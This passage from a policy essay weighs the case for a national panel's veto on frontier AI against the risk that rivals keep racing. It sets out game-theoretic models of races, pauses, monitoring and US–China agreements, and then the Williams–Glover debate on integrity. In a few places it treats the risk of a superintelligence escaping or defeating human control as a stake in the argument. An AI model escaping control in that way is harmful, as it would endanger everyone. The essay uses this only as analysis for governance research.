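The first revision lowers the payoff when both sides race, because a race raises the risk of several kinds of catastrophe. Solving alignment, the technical problem of making AI systems do what their designers intend, would remove only one of these risks. An aligned AGI could still help a dictator or provoke a rival into a preventive war.

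The second revision lowers the payoff from racing alone. A country whose AI has reached level 30 might dominate one at level 15, but perhaps not one at level 29, and theft and sabotage make a large lead hard to keep. Racing alone is then worth no more than mutual restraint, so the two authors conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy.

That conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because with the revised numbers a country still never does worse by racing than by holding back, and it does better by racing if its rival races. So it would still race if it saw any chance of its rival racing and thought it couldn't change that chance.

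The case for restraint needs a further premise, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum supply. They argue that a country that holds back makes its rival substantially less likely to race, because racing convinces the other side that it must race to avoid domination. The table shows how large this effect would have to be. Suppose the rival races with probability *p* if the country races, and with probability *q* if it holds back:

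- expected payoff from racing = 3 − 2*p*
- expected payoff from holding back = 3 − 3*q*

Holding back is better if it cuts the probability that the rival races by more than a third. For example, if the rival would race with 90% probability against a racing opponent, restraint would have to bring that below 60%. The authors warn against reading much into the numbers beyond their order, so the one-third threshold is only an illustration. But with any numbers in this order, holding back is better only if it changes the rival's behaviour.

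Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention in a footnote that human extinction may be much worse than domination by a rival, which would remove that requirement. If so, the worst outcome is the one in which both countries race, and a country never does worse by holding back than by racing. They set this possibility aside. They also take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race regardless, which many opponents of a veto think is the case.

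The authors reply that no rival is certain to race and that no AGI race had begun when they wrote in July 2025. Governments were investing relatively little in frontier AI, researchers still moved between countries, and developers gave away many leading models. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung still found in October 2026 that China did not appear bent on racing (*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*). They also doubt that Washington has raced consistently, since it has let Nvidia ship advanced H200 chips to China under certain conditions. But they think China may feel compelled to race if talk of a race takes hold, and they recommend that the United States improve safety on its own and with others.

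Rendall and colleagues also give a reason to doubt that restraint by one country is enough. When several developers disagree about what is safe, the least cautious may decide the outcome for everyone. A careful country can therefore still suffer a catastrophe that began elsewhere.

### Rules that cost little speed

A country might also lower its risk without slowing down much, and rivals would then gain little from its restraint. Abiri thinks licences, disclosure rules and mandatory testing slow developers only slightly. He writes that companies say well-designed rules streamline their work, and that investment flows towards regulated markets because clear rules reduce uncertainty about who is liable for harm.

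Much of the research on regulation and innovation concerns environmental rules. Abiri cites a 2017 review by Dechezleprêtre and Sato, which found that such rules generally had small effects on competitiveness and could encourage cleaner technology. He adds that emissions standards did not destroy the car industry and credits them with creating Tesla and BYD. But a carmaker could meet those standards by building a different car, while a developer forbidden by a panel to train its next model has no comparable option. Abiri's argument is therefore a much stronger case for a panel that sets conditions for development than for one that stops it.

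In Gan's three-lab model, a rule making every lab spend 25% of its compute on safety instead of 5% would lower the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 54%. The labs would speed up in response, raising capability research from 50% of their compute to 75%, which would offset part of the gain. Gan applies this to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The companies promised safety controls and audits, but the accord sets no limit on speed, so in his model it could lower the risk but wouldn't slow the race.

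### Two firms and a safety threshold

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) give a formal version of the argument that a rival's own fear will restrain it. They ask when two firms that care only about profit would slow to a safe pace without government intervention.

In their model, each firm chooses a speed between 0 ("pausing") and 1 ("racing") and can change it at any time. Its capability is the total of its past speeds. A safety threshold, which might represent the state of safety research or how well institutions have prepared, rises at a steady rate *g*, between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do. There is no danger while both firms' capabilities stay at or below the threshold. If either firm exceeds it, both face a hazard of disaster that depends on how far the more capable firm is above it. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

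Until then, each firm earns profit at the rate

profit = e^(*α* × own capability − *β* × rival's capability)

where *α* is greater than *β*, so both firms earn more when both advance equally. The firms discount future profits at a rate *r*.

Fudenberg and Koh compare two strategies. In the first, both firms race at all times. In the second, which they call pacing, both firms move along the threshold at speed *g* once they are level. If one is behind, it races to catch up, while the leader slows or stops at a point it chooses. But if capabilities are already far above the threshold, the leader would lose too much by waiting for safety to catch up, so it keeps racing.

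The outcome depends on the "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would make a race from the threshold worth as much to the firms as it is under the actual hazard. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies where neither firm can do better by changing only its own. The last column uses one of the paper's examples, with *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = 0.5.

| Effective hazard | Equilibrium | In the example |
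|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) | Only racing | Below 0.5 |
| Between the two limits | Racing or pacing | 0.5 to 1 |
| Above (1 − *g*)*α* | Only pacing | Above 1 |

The lower limit is (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), the amount by which profits grow faster when both firms race than when both pace. If the hazard is below this limit, the extra growth outweighs it, and no equilibrium keeps the firms pacing forever. The upper limit is (1 − *g*)*α*, the growth a firm loses by slowing from 1 to *g* when its rival always races. If the hazard is above this limit, the leader gains from slowing for a while even though its rival keeps racing.

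Faster safety progress, a higher hazard and more patient firms all make pacing easier to sustain. But when the hazard rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold, racing can still persist within some range, even if safety advances almost as fast as the firms can advance.

Gan's two-country model adds up the hazards from both countries, whereas in Fudenberg and Koh's model the hazard depends only on the more capable firm. In the latter model, a follower catching up with a paused leader adds no hazard until it overtakes, so the leader's pause can't backfire before then. Gan's assumption is better for accidents that any developer could have, while Fudenberg and Koh's suits dangers that come only from the world's most capable system.

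### Pausing alone

A national veto would matter most in the middle range of hazard, where both firms prefer pacing to racing but either pattern can persist once both expect it. At lower hazard, the firms want to race, and at higher hazard, the leader has reason to slow down anyway.

In Fudenberg and Koh's example of a leader slowing alone, the effective hazard is 0.9 and the leader is on the threshold with a small lead. If it slows until the follower catches up and both then race, it earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit rate, compared with 0.3448 if it races throughout. Slowing earns less because the leader gives up its lead for only a short period of safety.

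The loss is small, however. If the follower catches up and then paces too, the same formulas give the leader about 0.370. The leader therefore risks about 0.005 to gain about 0.025, so slowing is worth trying if it sees at least a 17% chance that the rival will join in. A country with a longer lead would have more to lose and would need more confidence in its rival.

A firm that pauses is also partly protected by its rival's self-interest. Suppose the two firms are level at the threshold and one stops. The other could race ahead, but a disaster would end its own profits too. It could instead wait for the threshold to rise and then move up safely, when it could still secure at least what a race from the threshold is worth. It will not accept an outcome worse than this safe option, which limits how much danger it will create. Because a disaster would hit both firms, this limit also protects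 the one that stopped.

Fudenberg and Koh repeat this argument from later dates to earlier ones, and each repetition raises the lowest payoff a firm can be sure of. From this they derive a ceiling on the probability of disaster by any given date. The ceiling is above zero, and it holds in every equilibrium they consider. It requires the threshold to rise at more than half of racing speed, the firms to discount heavily (*r* greater than *α*), and both to start level at the threshold. It also assumes that both firms know the hazard, so there would be much less protection if a rival thought the danger was imaginary.

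### Hidden capabilities

Secrecy makes pacing harder. Fudenberg and Koh consider firms that see each other's models only when they reach the public, after a fixed delay. Each firm paces as long as its rival appears to be pacing, but once it sees its rival racing, it races from then on. A firm that secretly races during a delay of length *L* gains a lead of *L* × (1 − *g*) before its rival can respond, and keeps it.

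If the hazard is too low for pacing, the delay makes no difference. If the effective hazard is at or above the upper limit, pacing can survive any delay. In between, when the hazard also stays below that limit at every distance from the threshold, pacing survives only if the delay is short enough. A delay of 1 is the time a racing firm needs to gain one unit of capability. With the example's values, *r* = 3 and a constant hazard above the threshold, the formula gives a longest tolerable delay of 0.09 when the hazard is 0.6 and 0.61 when it is 0.9. Pacing can therefore withstand more secrecy when the technology is more dangerous.

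If a panel controls only public release, a foreign government watching only a company's products could not tell whether the company had slowed down. Fudenberg and Koh suggest letting outside evaluators such as METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, observe research inside the companies. In their model, a hidden AI system is harmless until its release. The dangers of unreleased systems, which their model leaves out, also give a panel reason to look inside the companies.

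### Three labs and a prize

Gan uses a three-lab model to quantify what one developer's restraint achieves. The model covers the same takeoff period as his two-country model, but its three equal labs don't copy from each other. Each lab chooses a fixed share of its compute to devote to capability research. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three. If none happens, every lab keeps an ordinary business worth *B*, and one of them also wins a commercial prize worth *Π*. A lab is more likely to win the prize if it arrives earlier, and a one-year head start multiplies its odds against a rival by 2.5.

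Each lab counts only a third of the danger its speed adds, because it ignores the losses to the other two, and it also hopes to win the prize. It therefore accepts a month's delay only if the delay cuts cumulative hazard by at least 0.083. Together, the three labs would accept the same delay for a cut of 0.0025, since one of them wins the prize however slowly they all go. When the labs compete, they spend half their compute on capability research, and the probability of catastrophe is 75%.

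Gan then holds one lab to a lower share and lets the other two respond.

| Restrained lab's research share (%) | Rivals' research share (%) | Catastrophe, one lab restrained (%) | Catastrophe, same limit on all labs (%) | Share of the common rule's gain (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 35 | 57 | 6 | 27 |
| 5 | 44 | 65 | 40 | 28 |
| 10 | 46 | 68 | 52 | 30 |

In the first row, one lab nearly stops and its rivals slow down. Most of the fall in probability from 75% to 57% comes from removing the restrained lab's own hazard. If the rivals had kept to 50%, the probability would have been about 61%, so their response accounts for roughly four points. In terms of cumulative hazard, risk leakage is about −0.2, meaning that rivals remove about a fifth of a unit of hazard for every unit the restrained lab removes.

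Critics can cite the same row, because restraint by one lab achieves only 27% of what a common rule would. The common rule's 6% is a demanding benchmark, though, because it requires stretching the takeoff period from 18 months to 69. If the three labs could delay their arrival by no more than a year, the best common rule would leave a 47% risk.

Rivals do not always slow down. When one of *N* equal labs slows slightly, the others slow too if

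*Π* / *B* > *N* × (*N* − 2)

and speed up if the ratio is smaller. One lab's restraint improves its rivals' chances of winning, which has two effects. Each rival now has more to lose in a catastrophe, a reason for caution. But with three or more labs, extra speed also buys a larger improvement in its chances than before, a reason to hurry. A large prize strengthens the first effect, and a small one leaves the second in control.

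If one of three labs slows down, the others slow too only if the prize is worth more than three times a lab's ordinary business. Gan's baseline sets the prize at exactly three times, so a slight slowdown by one lab gets no response. The others do slow if one lab nearly stops, because that leaves something close to a two-lab contest, in which any prize is enough to make a rival slow. With five labs, the prize would have to be worth more than 15 times a lab's ordinary business.

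All of these figures come from an invented scenario. Gan chose the prize's share of total value, then set the reward for speed so that competing labs would spend half their compute on research. He also left out copying, gave every lab the same safety practices, and assumed independent closure, which removed the backfire in his two-country model.

### From firms to countries

Both models describe firms, but a national veto would bind all of one country's firms at once. For the United States, that would include several of the world's leading developers. Gan finds that a lab acting on a voluntary pledge would gain by speeding up again, but a veto would make that illegal.

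The direct reduction in danger could therefore be much larger than in Gan's table. If two of his three labs were in the country with the panel and both nearly stopped, adding up the hazards gives a probability of catastrophe of about 39%, even if the third lab kept half its compute on research. The probability is 57% when only one lab stops. Gan doesn't model this case, and the third lab might change its pace once it had no serious competitor.

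It is less clear whether a foreign government would respond as these firms do. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might apply to competition between the United States and China. The firms they model count only lost profits, and they note that pacing would be easier for firms that also counted harm to society. A government that cared about its citizens' lives would have that extra reason for caution. But it might value military power far more than any firm values a market. Neither model includes a country that would accept a high risk of disaster rather than let its rival win.

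The number of developers abroad also matters. If only one remained, it could slow down and still be first, but several would keep racing each other, and a veto in another country would not make them stop.

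## The view that restraint should depend on what rivals do

A panel could also agree to stop frontier AI development only if a named rival stops too, or only for as long as the rival does. Supporters of this approach accept that a country can lose by holding back alone, but they think its rivals would also want to hold back if each could be sure the others would. Whether that is true depends on what each country stands to gain and lose, and it differs between two simple models from game theory.

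### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

In a prisoner's dilemma, each country does better by advancing, whatever its rival does. The payoffs below come from Gan's model of an agreement between two countries. Each number is the payoff to the country choosing the row.

| | Rival pauses | Rival advances |
|---|---|---|
| Country pauses | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| Country advances | 3.2 | 1.0 |

If a panel binds its country to pause unconditionally, the rival can get 2.5 by pausing or 3.2 by advancing. The rival therefore advances, and the country with the panel gets 0.6.

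The stag hunt takes its name from a parable by Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Hunters can bring down a stag only if everyone stays at their post, but any of them can leave to catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) call the same game a trust dilemma and argue that it describes a race to superintelligence, AI that vastly exceeds humans at nearly every mental task. The payoffs below are adapted from theirs.

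| | Rival pauses | Rival advances |
|---|---|---|
| Country pauses | 10 | 0 |
| Country advances | 2 | 1 |

Here a binding pause has the opposite effect, because the rival then gets 10 by pausing and only 2 by advancing. A country advances only if it doubts that its rival will pause. With these numbers, pausing is the better choice if the chance that the rival will pause is above one in nine. But this threshold depends heavily on how bad it is to be left behind. If that outcome were worth −100 instead of 0, the country would have to be about 93% sure that its rival would pause.

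Like Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, Katzke and Futerman accept that the first owner would gain a decisive advantage, but still expect a race to risk war and dictatorship. They add that a system able to defeat any army could ruin even the country that won the race if it escaped control.

Their own example shows why such a country might build anyway. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence it builds, and a 20% chance that China will build one if it doesn't. If it considers both outcomes equally bad, it builds. It would hold back if the chance of China building one fell below 10%.

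A conditional veto can work in either game. If a country will pause when its rival pauses and advance when its rival advances, the rival in the prisoner's dilemma gets 2.5 by pausing and 1.0 by advancing, so it pauses. This works only if the country can see what its rival is doing in time to respond. Timely monitoring matters more in the prisoner's dilemma, where a rival gains by cheating even when it trusts the other side completely.

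### When self-interest supports a mutual pause

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, May 2026) presents a model of when each game applies. Two countries each choose between racing to superintelligence and pausing to make it as safe as possible. A country that pauses can still get there first, but is less likely to if its rival races. If the winner raced, it has a 15% chance of losing control of its system, which would harm both countries equally. This risk is zero if the winner paused.

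A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. Losing control is worth −*C*, where *C* can be far greater than 1. The results below use the paper's formulas and assume that the winner takes everything (*W* = 1) and that there is little uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. The clear leader has an 88% chance of winning if both countries make the same choice.

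| Cost of losing control (*C*) | Result |
|---|---|
| **Two equal countries** | |
| Below 1.6 | Both race |
| 1.6 to 8.9 | Either both race or both pause |
| Above 8.9 | Both pause |
| **A clear leader and a follower** | |
| Below 1.4 | Both race |
| 1.4 to 3.6 | Leader pauses, follower races |
| Above 3.6 | Both pause |

The middle range for equal countries is a stag hunt, and a conditional veto would help most there. In the middle range for unequal countries, the leader pauses even though it expects the follower to race, because it will probably win anyway and cares more about winning safely. The follower races because it sees a small chance of overtaking. Critics of a national veto expect China to act like the follower, but in the model the leader is still right to pause.

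A smaller advantage for the winner or more uncertainty makes a pause easier to sustain. If the winner's advantage falls to 0.7, equal countries can sustain a mutual pause once *C* reaches about 0.8. Doubling the uncertainty has nearly the same effect, because neither country can then be confident that a sprint would succeed.

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see losing control of AI as damaging. They cite expert letters and polls since 2023, and the safety institutes that governments founded after the Bletchley Park summit that year. This evidence shows growing concern, but it doesn't show how much military or economic advantage a government would give up for safety. It also predates President Trump's rejection of a slowdown in September 2026. The model assumes that a pause removes the danger completely, which biases its results towards pausing. It includes only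 two countries, which choose once, and the authors expect a pause to be harder to sustain with more countries.

### A witness that rivals trust

Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, also see the situation as a stag hunt. In their September 2026 essay, they describe a race among AI companies inside a race between Washington and Beijing. They argue that if each side could see the others holding back, no world authority would have to force anyone to stop.

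Landemore and Tang think this assurance requires verification and "a witness that is credible to all parties". Evaluators with access to AI companies could provide the verification. But a rival government has little reason to trust evaluators whom the companies bring in to judge them against limits the companies wrote. As the witness, Landemore and Tang propose a global assembly that would be independent of both companies and governments.

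Such an assembly would still need inspectors, since people chosen by lottery can't tell from a visit what a data centre is computing. Its advantage over a national panel is that no single government selects its members or controls everything they see. Chinese officials would have little reason to accept an American panel's assurance that American developers had stopped, because its members live under American law and would depend on American agencies for evidence. A national panel is better suited to promising that its country will stop than to certifying that it has. It could, however, make foreign or international inspection part of any order to stop.

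Katzke and Futerman also cite the political scientists Coe and Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because monitoring thorough enough to prove compliance often exposes military secrets. The problem is worst when a technology has similar civilian and military uses and is spread throughout the economy. Katzke and Futerman conclude that a treaty on AI in general would probably fail, but that one on superintelligence could work, because such a large project would stand out and nobody depends on superintelligence yet. A veto on frontier AI falls between these two cases, since today's most capable models are commercial products with many uses.

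### Two plans for an agreement

The most detailed plan for a US–China deal is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, also known as Plan A. The group describes it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In its scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the two governments delay it until 2040.

*Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post by one of the plan's contributors, explains how two governments that expect each other to cheat could still make a deal. They would take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, find the existing ones, and move them all to data centres that both sides can audit. The planners estimate this would cover 98.5% of existing chips. AI would keep improving under a capability limit that both countries would raise together. In the mid-2030s they would pause AI development at roughly the level of the best human experts and use the resulting systems to work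 on making superintelligence safe.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes stopping much earlier, before AI can automate AI research. Its authors, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit.

| | Plan A | Scher and colleagues' treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Main limit | A shared ceiling on capability that rises over time | No training runs above 10^24 operations, and a ban on research towards superintelligence |
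| Chips | All in data centres that both countries audit | Monitoring of any group with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025 |
| Length | Until about 2040 | Until researchers can show that superintelligence is safe, perhaps decades |
| Other countries | Follow the rules in return for shared benefits | Join, or face export controls, sanctions and possibly stronger measures |

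The treaty's training limit is strict, at about a quarter of the computation used for DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025. Developers would also need approval and monitoring for any run above 10^22 operations. The treaty covers research too, because better methods cut the computation needed for a given capability by about two-thirds each year. If that continued, inspectors would have to track ever smaller groups of chips, and eventually home computers.

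Scher and colleagues reject one-sided restraint. They estimate that an American pause would give the US about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, half the catch-up time in Gan's model. They estimate that a US–China deal without global enforcement would last perhaps a couple of years before somebody else caught up.

Their treaty may also come too late in its present form, because it concentrates on training. They warn that once someone has trained a dangerous system, governments would have to control its use as well, which requires more intrusive inspection. The unreleased models that Mills reported at Anthropic and OpenAI may already require such control.

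The plans differ most on how long a deal can last. Scher and colleagues want time to solve a safety problem of unknown difficulty, while Plan A's supporters expect any deal to decay. *Introducing Plan A* notes that Russia and the United States let their last nuclear arms treaty expire in 2026, three years after its suspension, and that the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. Hidden chips are another threat. The planners calculate that a country that concealed the missing 1.5% of chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage from them.

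*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A explains in detail how each government would see, and could destroy, the other's computing power, but includes no procedures for making decisions. Somebody would have to decide when to raise the ceiling, for instance. A citizen panel could set its own country's position on that question and so influence the pace of AI without relying on a veto that applies only at home.

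### Gan's agreement game

Gan calculates how long a mutual pause could last before cheating became too tempting. In his example, two countries agree to stop capability research for 36 months while continuing safety research. The payoffs are those in the prisoner's dilemma above. Both countries pay in advance for monitoring, and either can then secretly restart capability research. If monitoring exposes the cheating in time, the other country restarts too and both get the racing payoff of 1.0. If it doesn't, the country that cheated gets 3.2.

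Monitoring has to be good enough to deter cheating but cheap enough for both countries to accept. Gan measures it by how many times a month, on average, it would expose a cheat:

- least monitoring that deters = ln(2.2 / 1.5) / response window = 0.383 / response window
- most monitoring either country will pay for = 1.5 / 27 = 0.056 a month

In the first formula, 2.2 is how much better successful cheating is than a race, and 1.5 is how much better a mutual pause is than a race. The response window is the time the honest country has to discover the cheating and restart before it loses its position. In the second formula, 27 is the price of one unit of monitoring.

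When the leader is the honest country, its window for catching a cheat is the time the follower needs to draw level, which is 12 months at the start of the pause. Deterrence then requires only a 32% chance of catching a cheat within that window, because a cheat loses twice as much if caught as it gains if it succeeds.

The follower's catch-up time shrinks during the pause even if nobody cheats, because both countries keep adding chips and a secret programme that starts later moves faster. It falls to 8.6 months after a year and 5.7 months after two. As it falls, the countries need more monitoring. After 18.9 months, catch-up time drops below 6.9 months and they need more monitoring than they will accept.

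| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation holds |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never starts |
| Restarting takes one month | 14.8 |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Follower copies less and does more of its own research | 2.5 |

In Gan's simulations, matching safety research cuts the risk remaining after a 36-month pause by about a third, so both countries have more to lose by breaking the agreement. When monitoring costs half as much, cheating stops being a problem after month 31.8, because the pause will end before a cheating country could catch up.

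The last row assumes that copying supplies 41% of the follower's early progress instead of 81%. A more self-reliant follower closes the gap sooner, because progress from its own research doesn't slow as it catches up. An agreement between two countries at the same level is even harder, since either takes the lead as soon as it cheats. Such an agreement can work only if a brief lead isn't decisive.

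These dates depend on payoffs that Gan chose without evidence. The game also assumes that a follower gains something important by overtaking a paused leader. In his simulation, a cheating follower overtakes the leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and still finishes first, so the follower would gain nothing by cheating if only finishing first mattered.

The example also assumes only a 40% chance of catastrophe in a race. When Gan uses the 80% from his simulations instead, the leader would rather stay paused than race if a rival cheats, so its threat to restart isn't credible. The threat becomes credible only after about six months of safety research, and cooperation then holds only until month 10.4. Greater fear of AI gives countries more reason to want an agreement but can make it harder to enforce.

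Plan A's five-year pause is much longer than any of these periods. But Gan assumes that a cheater secretly runs its whole normal research programme, while a cheater under Plan A would have only the few chips it managed to hide. Joint control of chips could therefore extend the response window considerably, though it would also make the agreement much more intrusive.

### Making a panel's veto conditional

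A legislature could write a condition into the panel's mandate so that the veto takes effect only when a named rival adopts a matching limit. If the government judges whether the limits match, it can avoid a veto it dislikes by finding every foreign limit inadequate. Conditional promises can easily go unused. In 2007 the European Union promised to cut emissions by 20% by 2020 on its own, and by 30% if other developed countries made comparable commitments, but it never adopted the higher target. A rival could also abuse the condition by announcing a limit it didn't intend to keep. A mandate that named a figure for training computation and required inspections would make it harder for either government to abuse the condition.

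Two countries with such mandates could wait for each other forever. In a 2015 *Nature* article, "Price carbon — I will if you will", the physicist David MacKay and three economists proposed solving this problem in climate talks with a common carbon price instead of separate national pledges.

A simple game shows why a common commitment helps. Ten people have $10 each, and every dollar they pay into a pot is doubled and shared equally. A person who pays in a dollar gets only 20 cents back, so a selfish player pays nothing. But if everyone must pay the lowest amount that anyone offers, nobody can gain by letting the others pay more. Offering the full $10 is then safe, and if all ten do so, each leaves with $20. Similarly, panels in two countries could each state the strictest limit they would accept, and both countries would adopt the looser of the two limits on the same day.

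Another option is a veto that starts immediately and lapses if the rival breaks its own limit. Someone would have to judge quickly whether the rival had done so. In Gan's example, every month it takes to restart shortens the agreement by about four months, so a panel that needed several weekends of hearings to lift its veto would weaken the agreement it was meant to support. The panel could instead decide in advance that a finding by joint inspectors ends the veto. If domestic agencies made the finding, they might rely on secret evidence that the panel couldn't check, and developers eager to restart would have a strong incentive to encourage them to find a breach. The rival could also cheat in ways too small to count as a breach. And a panel that thought a race would be catastrophic might not want its veto to lapse even if the rival did cheat, which is the empty-threat problem in Gan's game.

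A fixed term avoids most of these problems because it doesn't require anyone to watch the rival. If the leading country's veto expires before the follower could catch up, the leader will still be ahead when it resumes building, whatever the follower has done. At the end of the term, the same panel or a newly drawn one would review the evidence and decide whether to renew the veto. Developers could abuse this by stockpiling chips and preparing a large training run for the day the veto expires. The government could also delay the review until the veto lapsed, unless the mandate automatically extended the veto until the panel met.

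A leading country may do best with a short, fixed-term pause that the panel can renew only if the rival has joined. In Gan's simulations, a 12-month mutual pause leaves a 27% risk of catastrophe, only slightly below the 29% when the leader pauses alone. The rival's participation helps mainly by making it safe to continue the pause. A 24-month mutual pause leaves a 7% risk if the first country to finish ends the danger for both, and 79% if it doesn't.

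A panel would still be unwise to use the whole year before asking rivals for a response. By then a rival that had kept building would be almost level, and agreements between near-equals are the hardest to sustain. The leading country has the most to offer at the start, when it has the largest lead to give up.

### The politics since September 2026

AI companies have moved towards conditional restraint faster than governments have. When Amodei called for a slower pace in September, he also promised independent evaluators continuing, employee-like access to Anthropic's systems and spoke of "global coordination". According to Landemore and Tang, Altman made the same promise about access within hours, and Elon Musk replied, "Dario is right". They also report that more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies have asked Washington to back an international slowdown, which assumes that other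 countries would slow down too.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September asks for much less. Each company promises safety controls, outside audits, a team to check that the controls work, and a board committee to oversee the results. Gan notes that the accord is voluntary and has no penalties. It says "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later, but even then each company could choose its own pace.

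In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that Trump also plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety and supports expanding data centres rapidly.

The accord sets no limit on speed that China could match. Its audits might have helped reassure a rival, but the companies don't have to publish the results. If the audits made safety research more productive, the labs in Gan's three-lab model would speed up, which would cancel 26% to 34% of the reduction in risk.

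It is uncertain whether China would accept a limit if Washington offered one. *Introducing Plan A* argues that it might, because China is behind and would gain from an enforced tie. Gao Wen's rejection of American calls for a slowdown is evidence against this, although those calls did not offer equal limits.

American voters appear more willing than their government to stop. Roussel and colleagues cite an October 2025 poll by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against superintelligence. In that poll, 64% of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. In 2023, about 60% supported the institute's call for a six-month pause. These figures don't show how much of that support would remain if China carried on.

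## The view that a veto is right even if rivals carry on

Some people would support a veto even if they were sure China would carry on. They argue that a country is responsible for the danger it creates, regardless of the total danger in the world, and that citizens may refuse to have a deadly risk imposed in their name. They also argue that a rival's willingness to do something wrong does not justify doing it too.

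This view assumes that the blocked work is wrong. An opponent can deny that, since the same models might also cure diseases. But a panel that votes for a veto has already judged the risk unacceptable, and according to the leakage objection, it should allow the work anyway because rivals will carry on.

### George and the weapons laboratory

The philosopher Bernard Williams described a similar choice in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (Smart and Williams, 1973). George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find a job. His health is poor, his wife has to work to support the family, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. When George says he opposes such weapons, the older chemist replies that the research will continue without him, and that the post will go to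 another young chemist who has no such objection and will probably push the research faster.

In the terms used earlier for a veto, *s* is 1 because someone else will do all the work George turns down, and *k* is greater than 1 because that person is more zealous. This makes leakage greater than 1, so George can slow the research only by joining it.

Utilitarians judge an act by its effects on everyone's welfare, so Williams thinks they must tell George to take the job, and must find the answer obvious. He blames this on a doctrine he calls negative responsibility, which says that if all that matters is how the world turns out, people are as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do.

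Williams's objection concerns integrity, the link between what people do and the convictions they have built their lives on. A utilitarian counts George's opposition to these weapons as one preference among many and expects him to drop it when it is outweighed. Whether it is outweighed depends on what other people intend to do, so George would end up working on weapons because another chemist is keen to. Williams calls this demand "an attack on his integrity".

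The same reasoning is a problem for critics of a veto, because it implies that the more careless a rival is, the stronger a country's reason to build something its own citizens think nobody should build. A government with reckless developers would in effect set its rivals' policy.

Williams doesn't think refusal is always right. In his second case, a traveller named Jim arrives in a South American town where soldiers are about to shoot twenty captives. The captain offers to free nineteen if Jim shoots one himself. If Jim refuses, he kills one person fewer and the soldiers kill twenty more, which is a leakage of 20. Williams thinks the utilitarian answer is wrong for George but probably right for Jim. He gives no formula for telling the cases apart, but he asks how much it matters that the captives are actual people standing there rather than hypothetical or future ones. Frontier AI looks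 more like George's case in that respect, since nobody can name its victims, but more like Jim's in the number of lives at stake.

A panel also differs from George in that he has his own convictions, while a hundred strangers chosen by lottery may share very few, and the country they decide for shares even fewer. George only refuses to do the work himself, but a panel would forbid it to other people, some of whom think it is right. To use Williams's argument, supporters of a veto must show that the work is in some sense the country's own. That is easier where the government promotes the work, as the White House does by backing a rapid expansion of data centres.

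### Glover's reply

Jonathan Glover answered Williams in a 1975 paper, "It makes no difference whether or not I do it" (published in Polish as *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej*, 2003). He writes as a consequentialist, judging acts by their total results. He admits that the excuse in his title sounds terrible, since it could also defend working as a hired killer or a gas chamber guard, jobs that somebody will always be willing to do. But he rejects several quick attempts to refute it, and he thinks it is very hard to refute for anyone who cares mainly about results.

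One way to defend this view is to ask what would happen if everybody did the same. If every country allowed dangerous AI, the result might be a disaster, so no country should. Glover follows the philosopher David Lyons, who held that the question has to include all the relevant facts. It then becomes "what if every country whose rivals would carry on did the same?", and the answer is the same as when we judge one country's choice by its effects. Leaving those facts out can lead to dangerous decisions. Glover's example is a state in a balance of military threats that disarms because everyone should, and is destroyed because nobody else did.

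Glover is also unpersuaded by what he calls the Solzhenitsyn principle. The Russian novelist Alexander Solzhenitsyn said in his Nobel lecture that a lie might come into the world and even rule it, but not through him. Glover objects that people who live by this keep their hands clean while others will probably suffer for it. He compares them to an old woman in Dostoevsky whom an angel is pulling out of a lake of fire with an onion. When other sinners grab hold of her, she kicks them away because the onion is hers, and it breaks.

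Glover thinks so many people admire those who refuse because they confuse judging a person with judging an act. If Jim couldn't bring himself to shoot, we could admire his horror of killing and still think he chose wrongly. We would admire him less if he explained that he had read an article by Bernard Williams and decided to protect his integrity rather than save nineteen lives.

Williams had already answered the charge that such a refusal is squeamish. Jim sees his reluctance as expressing a judgement that killing the captive would be wrong, not as an unpleasant feeling that he is selfishly sparing himself. Calling it squeamish doesn't show that the judgement is mistaken. Glover replies that moral feelings can be mistaken, like the guilt of an atheist who stays in bed on a Sunday, and that people can overrule them without losing their sense of who they are. He is right that a conviction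 needs testing, but if the only test is whether acting on it lowers total harm, the test assumes from the start that Williams is wrong.

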